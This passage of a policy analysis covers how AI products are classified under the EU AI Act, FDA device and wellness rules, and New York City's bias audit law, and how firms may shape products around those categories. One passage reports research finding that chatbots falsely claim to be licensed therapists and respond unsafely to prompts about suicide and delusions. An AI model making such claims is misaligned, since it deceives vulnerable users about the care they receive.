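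That is far less work than full compliance. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, cites an estimate that a company of 50 people would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply for one product. The estimate comes from research for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, three years before the Act became law. The Institute cautions that such costs are hard to estimate and depend heavily on the conformity assessment. Legislators have since extended a simplified form of quality management to all small and medium-sized firms, which may lower the cost. Still, a provider whose product is close to qualifying for an exemption could save a few hundred thousand euros by fitting within it.

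### A hiring tool, feature by feature

Suppose a company sells software that writes job descriptions from the tasks and required qualifications a recruiter enters. The software is not a product under Annex I. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the Commission accepts that a tool of this kind can fall within it. But the software only puts into words what a person has already decided, so the Commission treats it as performing a narrow procedural task. It doesn't evaluate anyone, so it doesn't count as profiling. The company documents its reasoning, registers the tool and has none of the high-risk duties.

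The table shows what would happen to this company under the Commission's draft if it sold a different version.

| What the tool does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags discriminatory wording in job adverts, using terms that experts have defined | Not on the list | It does not recruit or select anyone |
| Writes a description from the recruiter's own list of qualifications | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
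| Decides which qualifications the job needs | High-risk | It affects who can succeed |
| Converts CVs to one format and sorts degrees into standard categories | Probably exempt | Preparatory task |
| Scores CVs for fit with the job | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |
| Scores CVs, but a recruiter can override the score | High-risk | Its purpose is the same |
| Shows an advert to people chosen by their online behaviour | High-risk | Profiling |
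| Shows an advert to every visitor to a trade website | Not on the list | It targets no individual |

Some of these steps are very small. In a product that uses a language model, letting the software suggest qualifications might take one new line of instructions. A product manager could add it as a convenience without realising that the firm must now meet the full set of duties instead of only filing a registration form.

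A company's wording can also change how its tool is classified, though mostly by moving it into the high-risk category. If the company promises on its sales page to find an employer's five best applicants, ranking becomes part of the tool's intended purpose. Deleting the promise does not change that if the company's other material still promotes ranking.

A company also cannot, at least on paper, avoid the high-risk category by dividing a system into parts that each look harmless. If it sells a CV reader and a scoring module that work together, the Commission would assess the combination as a single system. A customer can change the outcome too. An employer that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties itself.

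Removing the score would change what the product does, not just its label. It is less clear whether applicants would benefit, because recruiters would still have to choose among them, by hand or with another company's software.

### A maintenance tool and the "safety component"

Predictive maintenance software uses sensor data to estimate when a part of a machine will wear out. Under Annex I, it is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and firms have had trouble applying that term. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study from a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, identified two problems. The software often isn't part of the machine it monitors, so it was unclear where the product ended. It was also unclear whether a system counted as a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the system failed.

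In July 2026, legislators rewrote the definition of a safety component in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledging that providers could not tell from the old wording whether they were covered. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Functions that only optimise performance, automate a task or add convenience are not safety functions. Software that schedules repairs to reduce downtime therefore has no safety function, but it would have one if its maker added an automatic stop to protect workers when a part is about to break.

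The part of the definition about failure leaves more room for doubt, because a maker can choose its product's purpose but not the consequences of a fault. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft, describes a system that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy, but could still be a safety component because a fault might lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A maintenance tool sold purely to save money might count for the same reason if someone could be injured when the tool missed a warning.

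Classification also depends on where a system is used. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, the same maintenance technique may be lower-risk on factory machinery and high-risk on wind turbines, which can be critical infrastructure. A supplier that sells the same program for both uses may have to treat it as two products.

The 2026 regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and it requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Until the Commission does so, a manufacturer can know that its component is high-risk without knowing the exact wording of its duties.

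### How often the category is unclear

In its 2023 study, appliedAI tried to classify 106 systems from a public library of business uses, covering ten corporate functions such as marketing, logistics and human resources. The Act was still under negotiation, so appliedAI relied on the drafts and positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. It classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The classification of the other 42 (40%) was unclear, so the high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%.

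Uncertainty about classification varied a lot by business function. Nine of the ten human resources tools were high-risk and only one was unclear, while seven of the ten accounting and finance tools were unclear. A company that sells hiring software therefore has less reason to be unsure of its category than one that sells accounting software.

The 40% figure measures how well analysts could apply draft law to short descriptions of systems they had not built. A developer knows more about its own product, and the criteria changed before the Act became law. appliedAI also learned from discussions with European institutions that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk.

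appliedAI predicts that companies in doubt will choose the high-risk category, but it did not test this assumption, so its study does not show over-compliance. appliedAI also reports hearing from vendors that companies were very reluctant to use AI at all if it might be high-risk. That evidence is second-hand, and it describes customers avoiding a product rather than providers doing extra safety work.

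The appliedAI Institute for Europe ran a larger classification exercise based on the final Act. It used a language model to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the public descriptions of 628 German startups. It then categorized each use by a vote among five language models, and human experts reviewed the results. Each startup received the category of its riskiest use.

The Institute could not classify 69 of the startups. One offered battery analytics that might perform a safety function, depending on where customers installed them. Of the remaining 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. Including the 69, the high-risk share is between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of them are high-risk.

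The Institute's 25.4% is the share of companies with at least one high-risk application, whereas the Commission's 2021 forecast was that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The Institute compares the two figures and concludes that the forecast does not hold for German AI startups. But if a startup has four uses, roughly the average here, and each has an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, the chance that at least one is high-risk is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. A rate well inside the Commission's range could therefore produce the Institute's result. A startup's products tend to resemble one another, so the true rate per application would be somewhat above 7%.

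The Institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions because there was no guidance on them yet, which probably inflates the count. The language models had labelled 197 startups high-risk (35% of the total). The reviewers moved 55 of these into lower categories and moved no startups into a higher one. They started from the models' answers, so their agreement with the models is not an independent check.

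The unclear share fell from 40% in 2023 to 11% in 2026, but the samples and legal texts differ, and when the Institute's reviewers disagreed, they could settle on the most reasonable category instead of recording a doubt. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the law has become more certain.

The Institute also reports that private funding does not yet differ by risk category. Average funding was €7.16 million for high-risk startups and €5.66 million for low-risk ones, but a few large investments dominate these averages. More importantly, the funding data date from July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force, so they can't show how investors responded to it. Median funding was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in every category, so the estimated first-year cost of one high-risk product would equal roughly 9% to 22% of everything a typical startup had raised.

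### What confuses the people who classify

Both of those studies relied on outsiders, whereas Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people inside a company classify AI systems. They built a web tool that assigns a category based on answers to a series of questions, and gave it to 78 employees of an industrial company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 employees work through real projects, including a chatbot and a system that detects fights on trains. The other 67 used the tool alone while it logged their clicks, then filled in a questionnaire.

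Participants had trouble with basic terms such as "AI system." They found "safety component" even harder because the AI Act defined it differently from some of the product laws the Act refers to, so an engineer who knew the term from machinery law could apply the wrong definition without noticing. They also struggled when a product had many functions or was still in development, because they could not say exactly what it was for.

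Participants had the most trouble with the question about product law, which requires knowing which of the Annex I laws covers the product and whether that law requires an independent assessment. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named this one. When asked about prohibited practices, some of the participants under observation mistakenly considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended use.

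Participants opened definitions and worked examples more than any other kind of help. References to the text of the Act were the least useful. Participants rated the availability of an expert highest in the questionnaire, but only about 9% of those working alone clicked to get the expert's details. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that an expert matters a great deal to the minority who get stuck.

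Even with this support, only half of those in the observed group who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool alone. The study does not report how often people reached the right category, so it can't show whether confusion leads more often to over-compliance or to under-compliance. It did find that some people who were unsure picked an answer and carried on. The economic models assume that a firm weighs the odds before it acts, but here the form might not record the doubt, and a manager who later saw the result would not know it was a guess.

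The participants worked without lawyers, although a company of this size has them. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that this resembles the position of a small firm. The resemblance is only partial, because an employee testing a research tool has much less at stake than a founder whose company depends on the answer.

### What the draft guidelines settle

The Commission's draft guidelines provide much of what these participants wanted: definitions and classified examples. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft guidelines* (2026) gives the consultation period as 19 May to 23 June. The Commission planned to consult a board of national representatives and invite further comments before adopting a final version, so the wording of the examples may change.

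The draft clearly classifies many hiring tools as high-risk, including those that rank candidates, score their interview answers or run background checks that produce risk scores. The Commission also wants providers to read the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The difficult cases depend on how much a tool influences a decision. The Commission asks whether a system "materially" influences a decision, but elsewhere it refers to tools that "appreciably" influence one or "meaningfully" affect selection, and it sets no measure for any of these. Sorting academic degrees into standard categories is preparatory, while labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not. A tool that puts incomplete applications at the bottom of the pile would fall somewhere between the two.

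The examples are also not always easy to reconcile. Suppose a job requires a lorry driver's licence, and two software tools apply that rule to the same people. The first shows the advert only to licence holders, and may fall outside the category because the licence is an objective requirement of the job. The second searches a CV database for licence holders and produces a shortlist. It would probably be high-risk, because the Commission puts sourcing tools that match candidates to a recruiter's criteria in the category.

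Firms have an obvious incentive to redesign products to qualify for a narrow exemption that saves a lot of money. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing for employers from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that many organisations have considered Article 6(3) as a possible way to avoid the high-risk category. This is evidence of interest in the exemption but not of redesign, because a firm whose tool already performs a narrow task can claim the exemption without changing the tool.

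The appliedAI Institute for Europe notes that staff scheduling software may be low-risk if it plans shifts from predicted customer numbers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. A provider could therefore leave the high-risk category by removing the employee data. Establishing that a provider did this because of the law would require the earlier version, the later version and some record of the reason. Neither the Institute nor Schnitzer and colleagues followed products over time. The EU database will list exempt systems, but an entry describing the finished product will not necessarily show which features the provider removed.

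### The postponed deadline

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III uses were due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

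Legislators blamed the delay on the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules. The European Union said the result was a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

For eight months, a company with a hiring tool did not know whether its deadline would hold. If it stopped preparing in November, it would save or postpone the expense if the legislation passed, but face the duties unprepared if the legislation stalled. The delay also made waiting more attractive to firms unsure of their category, because it gave the Commission more time to publish an answer before they had to spend anything.

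It is much harder to establish how many firms slowed down. Schnitzer and colleagues finished collecting data before February 2025, and the appliedAI Institute completed its study before the EU institutions reached a provisional deal in May 2026, so neither could record how firms responded to it. The Institute had recommended a delay because companies needed time and resources to apply the standards, and White & Case advised businesses to update their compliance plans once the delay took effect. Neither recommendation shows what companies did. Even a documented pause would be poor evidence about the effect of uncertain classification, because a firm that is certain its product is high-risk has the same reason to pause when the deadline may move.

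The transitional rules may have a more lasting effect on product design. A high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date generally does not have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in 2026 that one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

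This rewards a provider for launching early and leaving the design alone. A company that later rebuilds its ranking model to correct a bias becomes subject to every high-risk duty if the rebuild counts as a significant change. A competitor that leaves the same bias in place avoids those duties, although it may still be liable under discrimination law.

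## Health chatbots: wellness product or medical device

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or function of the body, unless a statutory exclusion applies. The law has no list of high-risk uses like the one in the AI Act. A company that makes a chatbot for anxious or unhappy people can therefore strongly influence its legal category through its claims about the product, although the WHOOP dispute showed that the FDA also considers design.

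### How a claim makes software a device

In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software, including healthy-lifestyle software, from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's current guidance on the healthy-lifestyle exclusion, *General Wellness* (2026), includes examples about stress and anxiety. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains the legal effect of each type of claim. Similar software could end up in any of three regulatory positions, depending on the claims made for it.

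| What the maker says the software does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Helps the user relax and manage stress | Not a device |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help with living well with anxiety | The FDA does not enforce the device rules |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Device |

The middle position depends on enforcement discretion, which means the regulator chooses not to enforce a rule. To qualify, a company must claim only that a healthy lifestyle "may help" reduce the risk of a chronic condition or help people live with it, and the link must be generally accepted in medicine. The company is less secure than one that never mentions a disease, because the FDA can change its policy even if the statute stays the same.

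The wellness policy also covers only low-risk products. The FDA excludes anything that pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples of excessive risk are physical, such as lasers, sunlamps and electrical stimulation of the brain. A chatbot poses none of these hazards, but a bad reply to a suicidal user could contribute to a death. The Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI products and that questions remain about generative AI.

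A second exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps someone make a medical decision. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a function must meet four conditions to qualify:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or continuous readings from a sensor;
- it works from medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines;
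- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition, however good its advice is. The FDA says it will not enforce the device rules against a program that suggests a particular antibiotic to a doctor based on symptoms and medical history. If the program sent the same suggestion to the patient, it would be performing a device function, and its maker would have to follow the device rules unless some other policy applied.

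### What the 2026 revisions changed

The FDA revised its wellness and decision support policies on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, then reissued the decision support guidance on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in the legal commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found that the agency had greatly widened the range of wellness products without changing the definition. This mainly benefited wearables such as WHOOP's band and did little for chatbots that only talk.

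Under the revised wellness guidance, a product may suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading falls outside its normal range, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse users, who will be told to seek advice but not why. A company that wants to stay outside the device category therefore has a reason to make its safety messages vaguer.

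The decision support guidance changed more. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options. The agency now declines to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It does the same for some risk scores, including one that predicts heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

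That heart program comes back under active regulation if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. In another example, the FDA accepts estimates of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. Developers have to judge for themselves where the line falls between one day and 90 days. The distinction does reflect a real hazard, since a doctor in an emergency has little time to check the software's reasoning. But Gonzalez and Newberger warn that risk scores may endanger patients if they haven't been properly validated, and question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety.

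### Woebot and the cost of becoming a device

Woebot was a chatbot that used scripted replies to guide people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety and depression. Its maker, Woebot Health, invested heavily in evidence. *Making behavioral health radically accessible*, a case study from the digital medicine society DiMe, reports 16 clinical trials with more than 1,800 participants and a certified quality management system. The company wanted to sell both wellness products and FDA-cleared ones. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the FDA gave the company's treatment for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status in 2021, which offers a company closer contact with reviewers but does not authorise it to sell the product.

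The company retired the app on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Those requirements were a problem even before the company considered adding generative AI. Once it did, it also lacked FDA guidance on how to test products based on large language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new that would avoid FDA oversight.

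Darcy's complaint is mostly about the duties of a device maker, not whether Woebot was one. A company that wants to advertise a treatment for depression knows it is making a device, but it may not know how many trials the FDA will want or how to test a model that can give a different answer each time. Woebot's plan for its next product is stronger evidence that the boundary between wellness products and devices affects product choice, because the company intends to choose a product partly for its legal category. Aguilar does not describe that product, so its safety is unknown.

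Another plausible reason for the closure is that insurers would not pay. Bradley Karlin, of the federal health research agency ARPA-H, told an FDA committee that insurers favoured FDA-cleared prescription products and did not yet cover standalone conversational tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Woebot's app was nonprescription and had no FDA clearance. This explanation overlaps with Darcy's, because clearance might have led insurers to cover the app.

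A scripted chatbot also had to compete with general assistants that could discuss anything, and users may have preferred those. Therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI in 2025, according to a Harvard Business Review ranking cited by the law firm Steptoe. Karlin said that most digital mental health tools have very low sustained use. DiMe credits Woebot with 74 million minutes of support for 1.5 million people, an average of about 49 minutes each. A smaller group may have used it much more, but the average does not suggest that most people came back for months.

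The lack of clearance also cannot explain the timing by itself, because Woebot had been available since 2017 and DiMe's case study describes its three main products as uncleared. Darcy's account better explains why the company gave up on authorisation than why it did not keep the old app running as a wellness product. Weak revenue would explain the latter, though neither Aguilar nor HLTH gives the company's finances.

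### How UpDoc kept the language model away from the dose

UpDoc, a small digital health company, makes an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Steptoe reports that the FDA cleared the app in December 2025 and that UpDoc calls it the first cleared medical software that uses a language model to talk to patients.

The app separates the conversation from the medical decision. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a health professional first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice or text. A separate part of the system calculates the next instruction from the professional's settings.

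Suppose a doctor's rule adds two units of insulin when the average of three morning glucose readings is above target, up to a maximum of 40 units. The patient says this morning's reading was 162 and she took last night's dose. The language model extracts the glucose value and the completed dose from her words. A fixed algorithm then calculates the average and applies the doctor's rule, and the app tells the patient the resulting dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, finds a similar division between language model and fixed algorithm in UpDoc's patents.

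The model cannot invent a dose under this design, which removes one serious hazard, but others remain, such as recording 62 as 162. UpDoc gave the FDA a risk analysis, software tests and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out critical tasks. The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, including new languages and ways of entering data, on condition that the dosing logic stays fixed and that imported values exactly match ones entered by hand.

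UpDoc did not need a clinical trial, and the FDA's summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin program called d-Nav. UpDoc was therefore still regulated as a device, but its architecture made it resemble a product the FDA already knew how to review. This can matter a lot because economists have found that the first device of a new type tends to wait longer for approval.

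The agency and the company seem to describe the product differently. The FDA does not mention a language model in its summary. Months after the clearance, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. The agency may see the model as a means of entering data and the algorithm as the device, which would reconcile the two accounts. If so, developers still have no precedent for a generative model that makes the medical decision.

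Woebot Health could not easily have copied this design. Engineers can separate the insulin dose calculation from the conversation, but in talk therapy the conversation is the treatment. A developer could limit a therapy chatbot to scripts, as Woebot did, but would lose most of what a generative model offers. The required evidence also differs. An FDA official told the November committee that the rules for existing digital therapies, which patients use alongside ordinary care, require well-controlled clinical trials.

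### Selling support as wellness

Slingshot AI sells Ash, a consumer app for help with stress and relationships, built on the company's own psychology-focused model. Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist who presented the company's work to the committee, argued that generative wellness products can stay low-risk under existing policy and do not need prescriptive new rules. When asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, he said Ash repeatedly tells people, before and during use, that it cannot diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care.

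Hull also described Ash's safeguards, but the FDA's summary of the meeting contains no test results for them, and the wellness policy did not require Slingshot to publish any. This makes Ash hard to compare with Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot from Dartmouth. Therabot's developers reported improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorder symptoms in a randomised trial, during which staff read every message and stepped in when necessary. Such a trial is expensive, and its results apply to a chatbot supervised by people.

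Disclaimers may not change how people use an app. Brooke Trainum, of a professional association, told the committee that users often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated advice, and that regulators may need to limit what the software does. If Trainum and Maddox are right, a disclaimer could keep a product in the wellness category without making it much safer.

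Joe Braidwood, who co-founded another wellness chatbot, Yara AI, reached a similar conclusion about his own product. He closed it in late 2025, writing that AI becomes dangerous when someone in crisis reaches out. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) also lists the blurred line between care and wellness among his reasons. Lazzaro's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) brought the decision national attention. Braidwood's reasons are self-reported, but they concern what vulnerable users would do, and a wellness label does not control that.

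Existing device makers use the same boundary. In 2024 Dexcom, which sells glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that turns a user's data into personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission, MedTech Dive reports. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative tools in medicine were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies were concentrating on administrative work and similar uses until the FDA explained what it wanted, because nobody wished to go first. This is the impression of one lawyer who advises such companies, but it matches the economic prediction that firms will wait when an answer seems likely and compliance is costly.

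### General-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot can do much of what a therapy app does without claiming to be one. According to Steptoe, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. MedTech Dive cites a study in JMIR Mental Health in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health.

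The FDA has largely left these products alone. Marty Makary, its commissioner in January 2026, said the agency would not try to shut down a service like ChatGPT or Google because of one inaccurate result, but would still guard against "major safety concerns" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). Makary was describing enforcement priorities, and under the decision support guidance, software that gives patients medical recommendations still meets the device definition if that is its intended purpose. The developer of a general assistant can argue that its product isn't intended for medical use.

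Such chatbots' statements do not always fit that reply. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Their research found particularly unsafe responses to prompts about delusions and suicide. A false claim to be licensed undermines a disclaimer more directly than a bad answer does, because it presents the conversation as professional care. But a chatbot may make that claim without its developer having planned it, which is hard to address with a rule based on the developer's intent.

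Device law puts a specialist company at a disadvantage. The company may build on the same model as a general assistant, add clinical safeguards, and then be regulated as a device maker because it tells customers what the safeguards are for. The general assistant's supplier has no matching duty under device law, although lawsuits over chatbot harm may give it other reasons to act.

### The advisory committee and what followed

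On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had not yet authorised any. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not cover broadly available AI tools, so the committee considered only products with a declared medical purpose.

The first hypothetical product the FDA presented was a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could widen access and shorten waits, but they worried about missed signs of self-harm, invented advice and overuse. They wanted trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list, measured both symptoms and how well patients functioned, and counted the safety emergencies that the chatbot missed. They also wanted testing to begin under a clinician's supervision.

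The committee was much more cautious about sale without a prescription. It would consider this for people with an existing diagnosis only if their depression was mild. It judged that current AI systems could not reliably perform the tasks needed to diagnose depression on their own, such as ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts. Members saw the highest risk in a product that diagnosed and treated several conditions, and they wanted a higher standard of evidence for children and adolescents.

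Members also asked for precise definitions that separate therapy from wellness. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, had told them that the distinction was flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. *Paranoid Android*, the law firm AGG's review of all 116 public comments, found a similar division between clinicians, who generally opposed AI as a substitute for licensed professionals, and some developers, who wanted rules that distinguished wellness tools from products with clinical claims.

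The meeting probably made the device category look more expensive to a company choosing between the two categories, without making the boundary clearer. The wellness guidance issued two months later said nothing specific about chatbots. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, which proposes no change in policy, according to the agency's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency left open which generative functions are devices.

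The paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition. Companies may wait a long time for an answer. Covington notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

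The FDA has made the device route easier for a few firms. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies collect data from real patients without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. Limbic can therefore offer treatment without describing it as wellness. The agency also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction". That guidance would help companies that have accepted the device category more than those still unsure about it.

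### State bans on AI therapy

Steptoe reports that Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. These state laws concern a professional service, whereas federal device law concerns a product and its intended use. A company that sells nationally has to decide whether its chatbot provides "therapy" under a state's law and whether it provides "treatment" under federal law, and the answers may differ.

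A company could respond to the bans by blocking users in those states, no longer calling its product therapy or bringing in licensed staff. Gray Sky AI's chief executive told the FDA committee that the company already has a licensed counsellor step in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. Removing the word "therapy" would fail if officials looked at what the chatbot does, just as WHOOP's disclaimers failed in 2025.

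A ban may also reduce the value of clinical evidence. If it covers FDA-cleared products, a company with a successful trial still cannot sell its product in that state, while a wellness app that avoids the word "therapy" may remain on sale there. Clinicians' groups asked the FDA for uniform federal definitions partly to prevent such differences, according to AGG. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Rhode Island still passed its ban six months later.

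### Who bears the heavier burden

Critics could conclude from these cases that the boundary penalises companies that seek evidence and rewards those that disclaim any medical purpose. The best support comes from two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger, who recall smaller and more cautious clients asking the FDA about products similar to those of large technology companies. These clients were told that their products were devices because they measured a bodily function, while the large companies' products remained on sale without regulation. The lawyers' recollections are not a representative sample, and the cases involved wearables, which the 2026 guidance now treats more leniently.

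Still, their account shows how asking can cost more than staying silent. In the earlier invented example, with amounts in thousands of euros, a company facing a lax regulator expected to pay 140 if it bought a ruling on its category and 160 if it ignored the question. Suppose the regulator tells 80% of the companies that ask that they are covered, but is less strict with those that stay silent. The expected cost of asking is then 20 for the ruling plus 0.8 × 300 for compliance, or 260, which is 100 more than the cost of staying silent.

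The law does not penalise research itself. Woebot Health ran 16 trials while its products were uncleared. A wellness company can run a trial too, but it cannot advertise that its app treats depression, however good the results. It may therefore get little commercial return from the trial, and a competitor that spends the money on marketing may do better. This could reduce safety investment even among companies that are certain how their products are classified.

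UpDoc is a counterexample to the broad version of the claim. It accepted the device category and won clearance without a clinical trial, because a fixed algorithm made its product similar to an older one. Clearance also has commercial value, since insurers prefer cleared products. The wellness category sometimes requires evidence too. Under the 2026 guidance, a wearable that displays blood pressure must show validated values. The claim fits mental health chatbots better, because a developer cannot separate the treatment from the conversation and the wellness policy sets no comparable test for what a chatbot says.

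Regulators also have good reason to ask more of companies that make medical claims. A person who believes an app treats depression may delay seeing a doctor or stop taking medication, so a false medical claim can do more harm than a vague promise of calm. This argument is weaker if people rely on wellness apps and general chatbots in the same way as apps that make medical claims, as Agnew and Ong's work suggests some do.

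A clearer boundary would help cautious companies that are now at a disadvantage for asking regulators how their product is classified. It would not remove the difference in cost between wellness products and medical devices, and a company that knew exactly which words to avoid could disclaim a medical purpose with more confidence. Covington reports that the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would narrow the cost difference, but patients would be using the product while the company was still collecting some of the evidence.

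## Hiring tools under New York City's bias audit law

Makers of hiring software have less control over how their product is classified in New York City than makers of health apps do, because the classification depends on how each employer uses the software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call the law the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

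### What counts as a covered tool

The law covers software that uses machine learning or a similar technique, produces a simple output such as a score or ranking, and serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in an employment decision. The city agency that enforces the law defined the quoted phrase in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer meets the definition if it does any of the following:

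- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Other limits are easier to apply. The law doesn't cover software that only transcribes interviews or converts file formats. It also doesn't cover a scoring formula whose inputs and weights a person chose by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The European Commission would probably treat many of these sourcing tools as high-risk.

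Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners about the law for *Auditing Work* (2024). Those who knew how officials had drafted it said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. In public comments on the rule, civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the condition, and the department kept it.

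### The audit and the notices

The auditor compares how often the software favours different groups. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get an "impact ratio". In one of the department's examples, the tool advances 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability.

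Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, an impact ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the department's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

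The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website. It must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool, and which qualities it assesses, at least ten business days before using it. The employer must also explain how to request another selection process, though it does not have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### One résumé ranker, several legal positions

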